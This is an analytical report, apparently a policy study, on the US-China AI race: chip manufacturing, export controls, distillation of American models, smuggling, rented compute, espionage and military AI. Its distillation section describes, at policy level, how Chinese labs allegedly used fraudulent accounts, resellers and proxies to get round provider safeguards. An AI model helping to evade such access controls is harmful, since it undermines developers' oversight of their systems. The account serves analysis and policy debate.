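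Neither chip figure covers a whole country. Google designs its own AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that it shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Huawei will make all year. Huawei also has Chinese competitors, such as Cambricon. The research firm IDC, quoted in Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (2026), counted 678,000 Nvidia chips and 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in China in the first half of 2026. IDC put Nvidia's share at 34 per cent, so suppliers other than Nvidia and Huawei must have shipped about 740,000. Even if all of those were Chinese and as powerful as Huawei's, China's output would be less than a tenth of Nvidia's.

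The American company Nvidia designs its chips, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, which China claims. A war or blockade there would badly hurt the American chip supply and would also hurt China's. In Epoch's modelling, China was 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States.

The investment row leaves out government funds and what established companies such as Microsoft or Alibaba spend from their own profits. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) cites an estimate that American firms spent $490 billion on AI in 2025. By May 2026, Epoch AI put AI capital spending at nearly $1 trillion a year. China's six leading AI firms bring in about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

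### Where Chinese chipmaking falls short

An AI chip combines processors, which do the calculations, with fast memory that feeds them data. Huawei designs the Ascend chips, SMIC manufactures most of the processors, and CXMT is China's largest memory maker. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the processing power of Nvidia's H100, which puts Huawei roughly four years behind Nvidia.

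Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer, and shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and export controls keep them out of China. SMIC uses older machines and exposes the same layer several times to get finer detail, which is slower, costs more and leaves more room for error. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process behind Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to stay about twice as dense as SMIC's until 2030, because comparable Chinese machines probably won't arrive before then. Nvidia also plans to stack processors in layers from 2028. Huawei plans to do the same, but does not expect to in its Ascend chips until 2030.

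Yield is the share of chips on a wafer that work. Flaws land more or less at random, so the share of flawless chips falls exponentially with chip area. With D flaws per square centimetre and a chip of area A, it is roughly e^(−DA). If D were 0.2, a number chosen only for illustration, about 26 per cent of 665-square-millimetre processors, the size Huawei used in 2025, would be flawless. At 400 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950, the share would be 45 per cent. Epoch thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank its processors. TSMC reportedly made many of the older ones, but Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, which gets far fewer good chips from each wafer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026).

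The tightest limit is currently high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Manufacturers stack memory chips vertically beside the processor so that data arrives fast enough to keep the processor busy. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States dominate the market, and Washington tightened controls on sales to China in December 2024. Chinese firms had stockpiled more than ten million stacks by then, but Epoch expects these to run out in 2026. Huawei has therefore split its newest chip into two versions. The 950PR has slower memory that is easier to get, and it handles the stage when a model reads the user's request. The 950DT uses HBM for the stage when the model writes its answer, which depends more on memory speed. Epoch expects Huawei to make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, of which half will be 950PRs and only about 240,000 will use Chinese HBM.

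Even 240,000 may be too many, because no Chinese manufacturer could yet make HBM in volume in late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). CXMT's version was reportedly still in trial production. Prices also suggest a shortage. Huawei raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 per cent in under two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), according to Ámbito's *Con Huawei al frente, los fabricantes chinos de chips aumentaron su precio* (2026), which relayed a Reuters report. Epoch had assumed a price of $20,000 when it calculated that Nvidia's B300 provides 3.4 times as much computing per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, the B300 provides about six times as much.

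Huawei's software is also weaker. Programmers have long experience with Nvidia's system, CUDA, and find Huawei's, CANN, much harder to use. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek could not complete a run and returned to Nvidia. Running a finished model is easier, and DeepSeek tuned its V4 model for Ascend chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found only one notable laboratory, Zhipu, that had disclosed training on Ascend, though others may do so without disclosing it. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least a few more years, though the more they use CANN, the more faults Huawei can find and fix.

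Huawei is most competitive at connecting chips. It links 384 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, and its next system is meant to link 8,192. Huawei says more than 1,000 of its large systems were in use by September, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). In the largest networks, though, chips that are far apart have to share crowded links, so software must keep related work on nearby chips. Huawei hasn't published the measurements outsiders need to check how well this works.

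By late 2026 all three Chinese companies were growing quickly. Huawei expected $12 billion in AI chip revenue for the year, up from $7.5 billion. SMIC reported record quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion and has been trying to increase its most advanced production fivefold in two years. CXMT had become the world's fourth-largest maker of DRAM, or standard computer memory, and earned about $19.6 billion in nine months, so it can afford to expand. But Huawei's chip output is growing more slowly than the market. It will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 chips in 2025, while the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year.

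Epoch also projected what Huawei could make with only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory and 2.7 times as much processing power per gigabyte, so it would produce nearly 200 times as much compute. By 2028 Nvidia's lead would shrink to 11-fold in memory but grow to 9-fold in processing power per gigabyte, and Huawei would make about 1 per cent as much compute. That is closer to a lower bound than a forecast, because half of Huawei's chips already use other memory and some use smuggled HBM. In an optimistic case for 2030, China makes 18 times as much HBM as in 2026 and Huawei produces 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, still fewer than the 23 million Nvidia will ship in 2026.

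### Lawful sales of American chips

The United States first restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, citing their military uses. Nvidia then designed slower chips that stayed within the limits. The government tightened the rules a year later, and Nvidia designed another compliant chip, the H20. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20, then reversed itself in July. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* noted that Nvidia had sold no H20s in China in the quarter ending that month. Beijing soon began discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip.

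After Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, the Commerce Department changed its rules in January 2026 to consider each application individually instead of presuming refusal. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100 and more memory. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions. Shipments to China cannot exceed half the number sold to American customers, an independent American laboratory must test the chips, and buyers must pass checks. A 25 per cent tariff also applies when the chips enter the United States on their way to China.

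Few of Nvidia's H200 chips reached Chinese companies. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each had American licences for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, citing Reuters, reports that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, and that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it had sold China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips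 in the previous quarter and had now stopped shipping them, but gave no reason for stopping.

By then the main obstacle to sales seems to have been in Beijing. Three unnamed people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*). The figure of 600,000 chips is uncertain. Dividing $2.4 billion by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, about a tenth of the price Epoch uses for a B300, so either Nvidia had not yet counted most of those chips as sales or the number is too high. If 600,000 is right, the chips in Hong Kong had about two-thirds as much processing power as all the chips Huawei will make in 2026.

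Opponents of the sales worry about how much computing power China would gain. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. China could then build some of the world's largest data centres and compete with American ones abroad. Supporters worry more that blocking the sales would drive Chinese developers to Huawei. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued that shutting American chipmakers out would help their Chinese competitors. He called DeepSeek's shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. Developers who learn CUDA tend to keep buying Nvidia's chips, and those who switch help Huawei improve its software.

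Both sides have some evidence. *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (Channel Insider, 2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DTs at a new site in Inner Mongolia, half as many as Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei is therefore gaining important customers. But Beijing held back the H200s even after Washington approved them, so it is doubtful that more sales would have kept China dependent on Nvidia. Memory supply limits Huawei's output, and Huawei can probably sell everything it makes, so for the next few years each H200 would mostly add to China's compute instead of replacing a Huawei chip. That favours the opponents of selling, at least until Huawei gets enough memory.

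### Could electricity, talent or data make up for the shortage?

Cheap electricity helps China use less efficient chips. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia uses 170 megawatts for 81,000 H100-equivalents, or about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2 uses 946 megawatts, or about 0.9 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The Chinese site therefore needs more than twice as much power for the same computing. China can supply the extra power, because even at Horinger's rate, all the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would need less than two gigawatts, about the output of two large nuclear reactors.

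Qian objects that electricity cannot replace missing chips and memory. This is stronger than Qian's other two objections, that industry uses almost two-thirds of China's electricity and that China generates less per person than the United States. Neither of those matters much if a year's supply of chips needs the output of only two reactors.

China's electricity supply could matter more later. At Colossus 2's rate of power use, Nvidia's 2026 chips would need about 20 gigawatts, though its newest ones are more efficient. If American companies cannot connect data centres to the grid quickly enough, some of their chips will go unused. Inner Mongolia plans to increase its computing capacity more than tenfold. Trivium China (2026) thinks the plan does not assume access to Nvidia's chips, so officials are betting that Chinese manufacturers will supply them instead. If high-bandwidth memory (HBM)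 becomes plentiful in China around 2030, those sites could let China use its electricity advantage.

China has enough talented researchers to compete. It produced 30 notable models in 2025 to America's 50, with about a seventh as much compute. The founder of Moonshot AI and Tencent's chief AI scientist both returned from the United States, and DeepSeek has shown that China can train good researchers at home. But of 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still there in 2025, according to Qian. People of Chinese origin made up 35.7 per cent of America's top AI researchers that year. These figures show that the United States still keeps most of the researchers it attracts, but they leave out younger researchers who never went abroad, so they don't measure the strength of China's own training well.

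American companies also offer higher pay and more compute. Qian estimates that Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth as much as American ones. Epoch finds a smaller difference for junior staff, who earn about twice as much at OpenAI and Anthropic as at DeepSeek after adjusting for living costs. Money and patriotism could persuade more researchers to return to China, but those who want to test large models would still have fewer chips there. The chip shortage therefore weakens China's advantage in talent.

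The claim that China has an advantage in data is weaker. Its government can collect enormous amounts of information through surveillance, and it treats data as a national asset. But developers train language models first on text from the internet, and Chinese makes up only about 1.1 per cent of web content. Platforms such as WeChat also block outside crawlers, and Chinese companies have little reason to share data with one another. Chinese and American laboratories therefore start with much the same material.

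Laboratories are also putting more of their compute into later training, in which models practise particular tasks and learn from feedback. Qian cites an estimate that this stage took about 5 per cent of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55 per cent by late 2026. This training requires well-designed tasks and expert examples, some of which Chinese laboratories still buy from outside suppliers. China may have a better chance with robots, because its factories could record how machines handle real objects, and web pages don't contain that data.

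## How much do distillation, smuggling and espionage narrow the gap?

Chinese laboratories would probably trail American ones by about a year, instead of four to eight months, if they could not train on the outputs of American models. This estimate is rough, and distillation is only one way they draw on American technology.

Technology crosses between the two countries through four channels. Distillation transfers a model's skills without revealing its inner workings. Smuggling and renting supply the processing power that American export controls are meant to deny. Theft can yield engineering secrets or even a model's weights, the trained numbers that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run it. The fourth channel is lawful and includes published papers, open-weight models, and people who take what they know to new jobs.

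### What distillation can and cannot copy

To distil a model, a laboratory sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Anthropic, OpenAI and most other leading developers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

Distillation saves the most compute in the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a developer gives a model a problem, lets it try many times and rewards the attempts that work. Most of the computation goes into failed attempts. A distiller collects only the finished solutions, so it skips the trial and error. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own strongest model, and the small model's score on a mathematics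 test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

Some skills are easier to copy through distillation than others. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide the full reasoning their models produce before they answer, so a rival learns much less when the answer is a single number. Programming is harder to protect because, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* explains, a model that edits files and runs tests usually does so on the customer's own machine, where the customer sees every step. A laboratory that records these steps can run the code to check that it works and train on the successes.

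Hacking skills should be the hardest to copy through distillation, because Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for cyberattacks. The Decoder suggests that this is why Kimi K3 did so much worse on browser exploits than on general tests. But the British AI Security Institute found GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in hacking, about the same lag as in other skills. If distillation closed half the gap in most skills and none of it in hacking, Chinese models would be about a year behind in hacking. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) likewise cites the cyber ability of an earlier GLM model to dispute the White House's claim that copies never match the original's full performance. Hacking may depend mostly on general programming skill, which distillation does transfer, or distillation may matter less than its critics think.

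### What American companies allege

*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American work. Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not offer Claude in China. *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* (Tom's Hardware) reports that the laboratories bought access from resellers, who spread the traffic over large pools of accounts and mixed it with ordinary requests.

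By September Anthropic's figures were more than ten times larger. The table puts the two disclosures side by side.

| Laboratory | Exchanges with Claude, February disclosure | Exchanges with Claude, September disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million (May to July) |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million (May to July) |
| MiniMax | 13 million | – |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million (14 days in July) |
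| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million (17 days in June and July) |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 (20 days in March and April) |

The September figures come from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The totals cover different periods, so they aren't directly comparable. Alibaba's averages about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek's almost 900,000. Counting exchanges also overstates the number of examples to learn from, because an AI agent may need dozens of exchanges to finish one programming task.

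American officials backed the companies. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, and on 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency accused six Chinese firms of targeting Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

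China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". In late July Beijing also accused American firms of copying Chinese models, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *États-Unis ou Chine* (2026). In private, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against real intellectual property theft, but made no specific commitments.

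The best-supported claim is simply that Chinese developers distil American models. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and official documents, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, found that many openly describe training on the outputs of American models. Chinese models sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence of distillation, because chatbot transcripts are common online and any developer might collect them.

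Evidence about particular models is weaker. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of using Anthropic's Fable to improve Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes researchers who see no evidence for this and credit Moonshot's own technical advances. Fable 5 was only five weeks old when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, so it could have influenced the end of the training but not most of it. According to Anthropic, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

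Whether distillation is theft is partly a legal question. LawAI, a research institute on AI law, objects to the phrase "model theft" because a distiller never breaks into the developer's systems or obtains the weights. Distillation itself is not illegal, though creating fraudulent accounts breaks the providers' terms of service. The label matters less for the balance of power than how much skill distillation transfers, which neither side has measured directly.

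### Is copying worth six months?

The best-known estimate comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. As ChinaTalk recounts it, the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP estimated that this advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then used the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's with R1, to estimate that distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months.

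A simple model reproduces the 13 months. Suppose a model's ability depends on the compute used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods, and suppose both countries have the same methods. If the American laboratories have R times as much compute and the product of compute and efficiency grows g-fold a year, the follower's lag in months is

12 × ln R / ln g

If compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency threefold, which is near Epoch AI's long-standing estimates, then g is 12 and a 16-fold advantage (R = 16) gives a lag of 13.4 months. Quadrupling the follower's compute would cut R to 4 and halve the lag. That is why 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

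The lag depends heavily on both the compute ratio and the yearly efficiency gain. The table below shows the lag in months for three compute ratios. The smallest, seven, is the ratio of the two countries' total compute. The largest, 49, is the top of IFP's range for chips made in 2026 if China received no American ones. Estimates of yearly efficiency gains vary even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that after a year, followers will match an existing model with perhaps 20 times less compute, with a plausible range from 2 to 200.

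| American compute advantage | Efficiency gains of 2× a year | 3× a year | 20× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7× | 11 months | 9 months | 5 months |
| 16× | 16 months | 13 months | 8 months |
| 49× | 22 months | 19 months | 11 months |

Given the measured average lag of seven months, copying and everything else that helps China would narrow the gap by two to twelve months with threefold gains, but by only about a month with twentyfold gains and a 16-fold compute advantage. The threefold column is the better guide to a world without copying, because MIRI's rate describes followers catching up with models that already exist. Some of those followers probably distilled the leaders, so the rate includes part of the effect that IFP was trying to isolate. Even the threefold rate is doubtful. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, relaxing some assumptions could change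 some estimates of software progress by close to a factor of ten.

Six months is still a sensible central guess. Hindustan Times reports that researchers put Chinese models about three to six months behind, and that Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk puts the total benefit of following somewhat above IFP's 6.5 months, because a follower also saves money in other ways. Training tasks and specialised data that are expensive for American laboratories may sell for a tenth of the price a few months later.

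The new safeguards could be a better test than any of these calculations. In October Anthropic said early results showed that distillers were getting 90 to 99 per cent less data. If distillation closes half the gap, Chinese models that depend on fresh American outputs should fall further behind during 2027. If the lag stays near seven months, IFP's figure is probably too high. Distillers may find ways round the safeguards, as Anthropic expects. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Researchers have also trained models to reconstruct plausible reasoning from only a question, its answer and a short summary.

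### Papers, open models and people

China also benefits from lawful flows of ideas, which the calculation above includes by assuming that both countries have the same methods. Competitors learn what is possible from a breakthrough even when its inventor explains little. Epoch AI notes that after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other laboratories soon built their own.

Open-weight models now carry more technology out of China than into it. Luong's *Two Loops* (2026) counts more than 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. American companies can study and use these models too. When a Chinese laboratory publishes a model, other Chinese laboratories soon benefit from its advances, including any that came from distilling an American model. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) therefore treats a single successful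 distillation campaign as a gain for the whole Chinese industry.

The number of AI researchers and engineers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, according to Stanford figures cited in SAN's *The US is winning the AI race*. Most of the Chinese researchers already in America have stayed, so the decline will mainly affect the next generation. It slowly weakens the American lead in talent and, unlike smuggling or espionage, involves no rule-breaking.

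### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Smugglers supplied perhaps a third of the compute China had at the end of 2025. In one court case, smugglers replaced the labels on Nvidia chips with those of an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Those charges have not yet been tested in court.

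The largest known evasion of export controls involved processors that TSMC made for a front company. According to ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, about three million of them reached Huawei. That is twice the number of Ascend chips Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, though Huawei's older designs used two processors in each chip.

Enforcement can work when a transit country cooperates. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the country began requiring permits to export AI chips, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 per cent.

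Renting chips was easier than smuggling them and, until November 2026, largely legal, because American law restricted selling chips to Chinese companies but not selling time on them. ByteDance runs a cluster of Nvidia's best chips in Norway, and Tencent has a deal to rent from the American company Oracle. Most of the rented compute is in Malaysia and Singapore. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases holding 15 hard drives each, because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers and planned to fly home with the finished model.

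On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to close this route, which took effect three days later. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that will give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of computing power used in American chip rules. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts that at about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips. The 300 servers in Malaysia would have held about 2,400 chips if they had the usual eight each, roughly three times the limit.

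A cluster at the limit, with 750 H100s running at a third of their theoretical speed, could still do the calculations Epoch attributes to DeepSeek's R1 in about six months. Frontier models need far more computation, and a laboratory that waits six months for one run cannot test many ideas.

The rule is also meant to prevent simple workarounds. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one and that access through an intermediary also counts. Suppliers need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies that meet reporting requirements. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also applies when a data centre's owner trains a model and supplies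 it to a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

A court might not uphold all of this. The department had previously advised that its export rules did not cover selling computing capacity, because nothing crosses a border to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the department had supported a bill to give it this authority. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to close the loophole, but the Senate had not passed it by May. Enforcement will also be difficult, since officials must find out who ultimately owns the customers of private data centres on several continents.

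Early signs suggest that losing rented compute hurts. In late November, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* relayed reports that Zhipu had delayed its releases and that Asian data centres had spare capacity. The rule was only days old, so much of that effect must have come from earlier pressure on the data centres. A company that loses rented chips also loses some of the benefit of distillation, because training on millions of copied answers takes compute.

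### Stolen secrets and the Soviet bomb

In the best-known AI theft case, Google engineer Linwei Ding copied thousands of pages of confidential documents about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while setting up a company in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The espionage counts required the jury to find that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, but not that anyone in China had used the documents.

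Thieves have targeted chip technology too. In February 2025 a South Korean court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, the company China now relies on to solve its memory shortage. That July a Dutch court sentenced a Russian engineer to three years for sharing confidential information from ASML and the chipmaker NXP with a contact in Russia. Russian intelligence has also broken into large American software companies. Microsoft disclosed in 2024 that a group tied to Russia's foreign intelligence service had read senior staff's emails and accessed some of the company's source code.

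American agencies spy on Chinese technology companies too. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency had entered Huawei's servers and copied source code. American officials say they do not steal secrets to help American companies. Because American models are ahead, the United States has less to gain from copying Chinese models than from learning what they can do.

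None of these cases involved the weights of a frontier model. Those would be far more valuable, because they would give a laboratory the model itself rather than the imperfect imitation that distillation produces. At one byte each, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fit on a single portable hard drive. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of security. It judged that no laboratory could yet reach the highest level, which would stop the most determined operations by the most capable states. A thief would still need enough chips to run the model for many users, and the model would lose value as newer ones appeared. But a well-timed theft could erase a lead of several months, and the victim might never find out.

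Such a theft helped the Soviet Union build its first atomic bomb sooner. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was close to a copy. In 1951 the US Congress's atomic energy committee estimated that espionage had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage, which would mean that spying shortened the American monopoly from six or seven years to four.

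Soviet scientists had stolen drawings of the American bomb, but they still had to build reactors and find enough uranium. Chips are a similar constraint for China today. Copying also did not keep the Soviet Union in second place, since by 1951 it had tested a bomb of its own design that was lighter and more powerful than the copy.

Copying worked less well for Soviet chipmakers. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites Chris Miller's account in *Chip War* of an official who handed engineers a smuggled American microchip and told them to copy it exactly. A country has to learn how to make an atomic bomb only once, but American chips improved so quickly that each Soviet copy was out of date when it appeared. AI is more like chips, because a distiller always works from a model that is already dated.

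Zhang Yiming, ByteDance's founder, has banned his AI division from distilling other companies' models. The Information attributed the ban to fear of the White House, while the Chinese outlet LatePost reported a second reason, that distilling Claude might close the gap but was very unlikely to let ByteDance surpass it. If ByteDance now falls behind Moonshot and Alibaba, that will be evidence that those two companies owe much of their progress to distillation.

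## What are the American and Chinese armed forces doing with AI?

American forces have used AI to help find targets in a war, while the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, has tried similar software only in exercises. China's advantage is in production, since it has more warships than the United States and could make far more drones. The American lead of four to eight months in AI models has so far made little difference to either side's weapons. Hacking is the clearest exception, because American spies have a model that no Chinese laboratory is known to have matched.

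### What each side wants from AI

Both armed forces want to shorten the kill chain, the process of finding a target, identifying it, deciding whether to attack, striking and checking the damage. If a missile launcher drives away ten minutes after firing, an army that takes half an hour to respond will miss it. Much of the delay comes from people searching through images and passing messages between headquarters, and software can speed up both.

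Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force in a strategy published in January 2026. The strategy set up seven fast-moving projects, including one to develop drone swarms with private companies and another to build AI agents that help plan operations. It also required that the newest commercial models reach military users within 30 days of public release and that contracts with AI companies allow "any lawful use". Hegseth argued that moving too slowly was riskier than deploying imperfect systems.

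A separate Pentagon directive, last revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" in autonomous weapons. It does not ban such weapons or require a person to approve every shot. Senior officials must review most new designs that would select and attack targets on their own.

The PLA calls its goal intelligentized warfare, in which AI is built into weapons, targeting, command and logistics. Its theorists see this as the third stage of military modernisation, after mechanisation (tanks and aircraft) and informatization (computer networks that link them). According to the Pentagon's annual report on China, quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China’s Military*, Beijing expects this change to bring the "next revolution in military affairs".

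PLA writers describe a more automated future than American doctrine does. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a study by Chai Shan, a Chinese military author, who called intelligentized air combat inevitable. He expects uncrewed aircraft to lead the fighting and adapt to one another under AI management, while crewed aircraft operate alongside drone formations. Because the study is a forecast, it is evidence of ambition but provides little evidence of what the PLA can do today.

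The PLA formed many of these ideas by watching the United States. Its commentators often cite American operations as examples of effective unmanned combat, according to *Lessons learned with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by the Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank. Several large Chinese drones also resemble the American Reaper. The two doctrines now differ more in their starting points than in their aims, because American commanders are adding AI to a way of fighting they have practised for decades.

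### Money, ships and drones

The United States spent $954 billion on its armed forces in 2025, nearly three times China's estimated $336 billion, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says* (2026) cites those totals alongside a new estimate by the Long Term Strategy Group, a Washington defence consultancy, that China now spends more than the United States on military equipment.

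| | United States | China | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total military spending, 2025 | $954 billion | $336 billion | SIPRI |
| Equipment purchases, 2024 | $152 billion | $158 billion (disputed) | Long Term Strategy Group |
| Warships and submarines, 2024 | 296 | more than 370 | US Navy, Pentagon |
| Aircraft carriers, end of 2025 | 11 | 3 | US Navy, Pentagon |
| Small drones a year | about 50,000 (Army purchases) | more than 8 million (possible output) | US Army secretary |

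The equipment figures are the least certain of these. La Nouvelle Tribune's *La Chine dépense plus que les États-Unis en achats d'armements* (2026) explains that the consultancy converted Chinese spending at purchasing power parity, which measures what the money buys at Chinese prices instead of its value at market exchange rates. Applied to China's whole economy, that method roughly doubles the dollar total. China's lead in equipment is only 4 per cent, so the United States would be ahead if the conversion inflated the Chinese figure by even 5 per cent. Some researchers reject the method for weapons, and Michael Swaine of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours a more restrained foreign policy, accuses the consultancy of exaggerating the threat.

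Even so, the comparison captures a real difference. The Pentagon spends most of its budget on running and maintaining its forces, whereas China gives more priority to new weapons. China also concentrates on the waters near its coast, while American forces are spread around the world.

China has more warships than America, but America's are larger on average and its carriers carry more aircraft. China can replace lost ships more easily. A US naval intelligence slide that became public in 2023 put China's shipbuilding capacity at more than 200 times America's, although most of that is in yards that build merchant ships. The Pentagon expects China to have nine carriers by 2035.

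Daniel Driscoll, the Army secretary, told Reuters in November 2025 that the US Army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted to buy at least a million in total over the next two or three years. He estimated that Russia and Ukraine each made about four million a year and that China could probably make more than twice that number. Even if Driscoll's plan succeeds, the Army's yearly purchases will be only about a twentieth of what he thinks China could produce. This compares American purchases with Chinese production capacity, and China's factories mostly make civilian drones, which would take some time to convert to weapons. The gap is still too wide for these differences to put the US Army ahead.

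The United States plans to catch up. For 2026 the Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems, including $9.4 billion for aircraft. For 2027 it requested more than $50 billion for a single organisation, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as part of a proposed $1.5 trillion defence budget. Congress had not finished with that budget by December 2026, so the $50 billion was still only a request.

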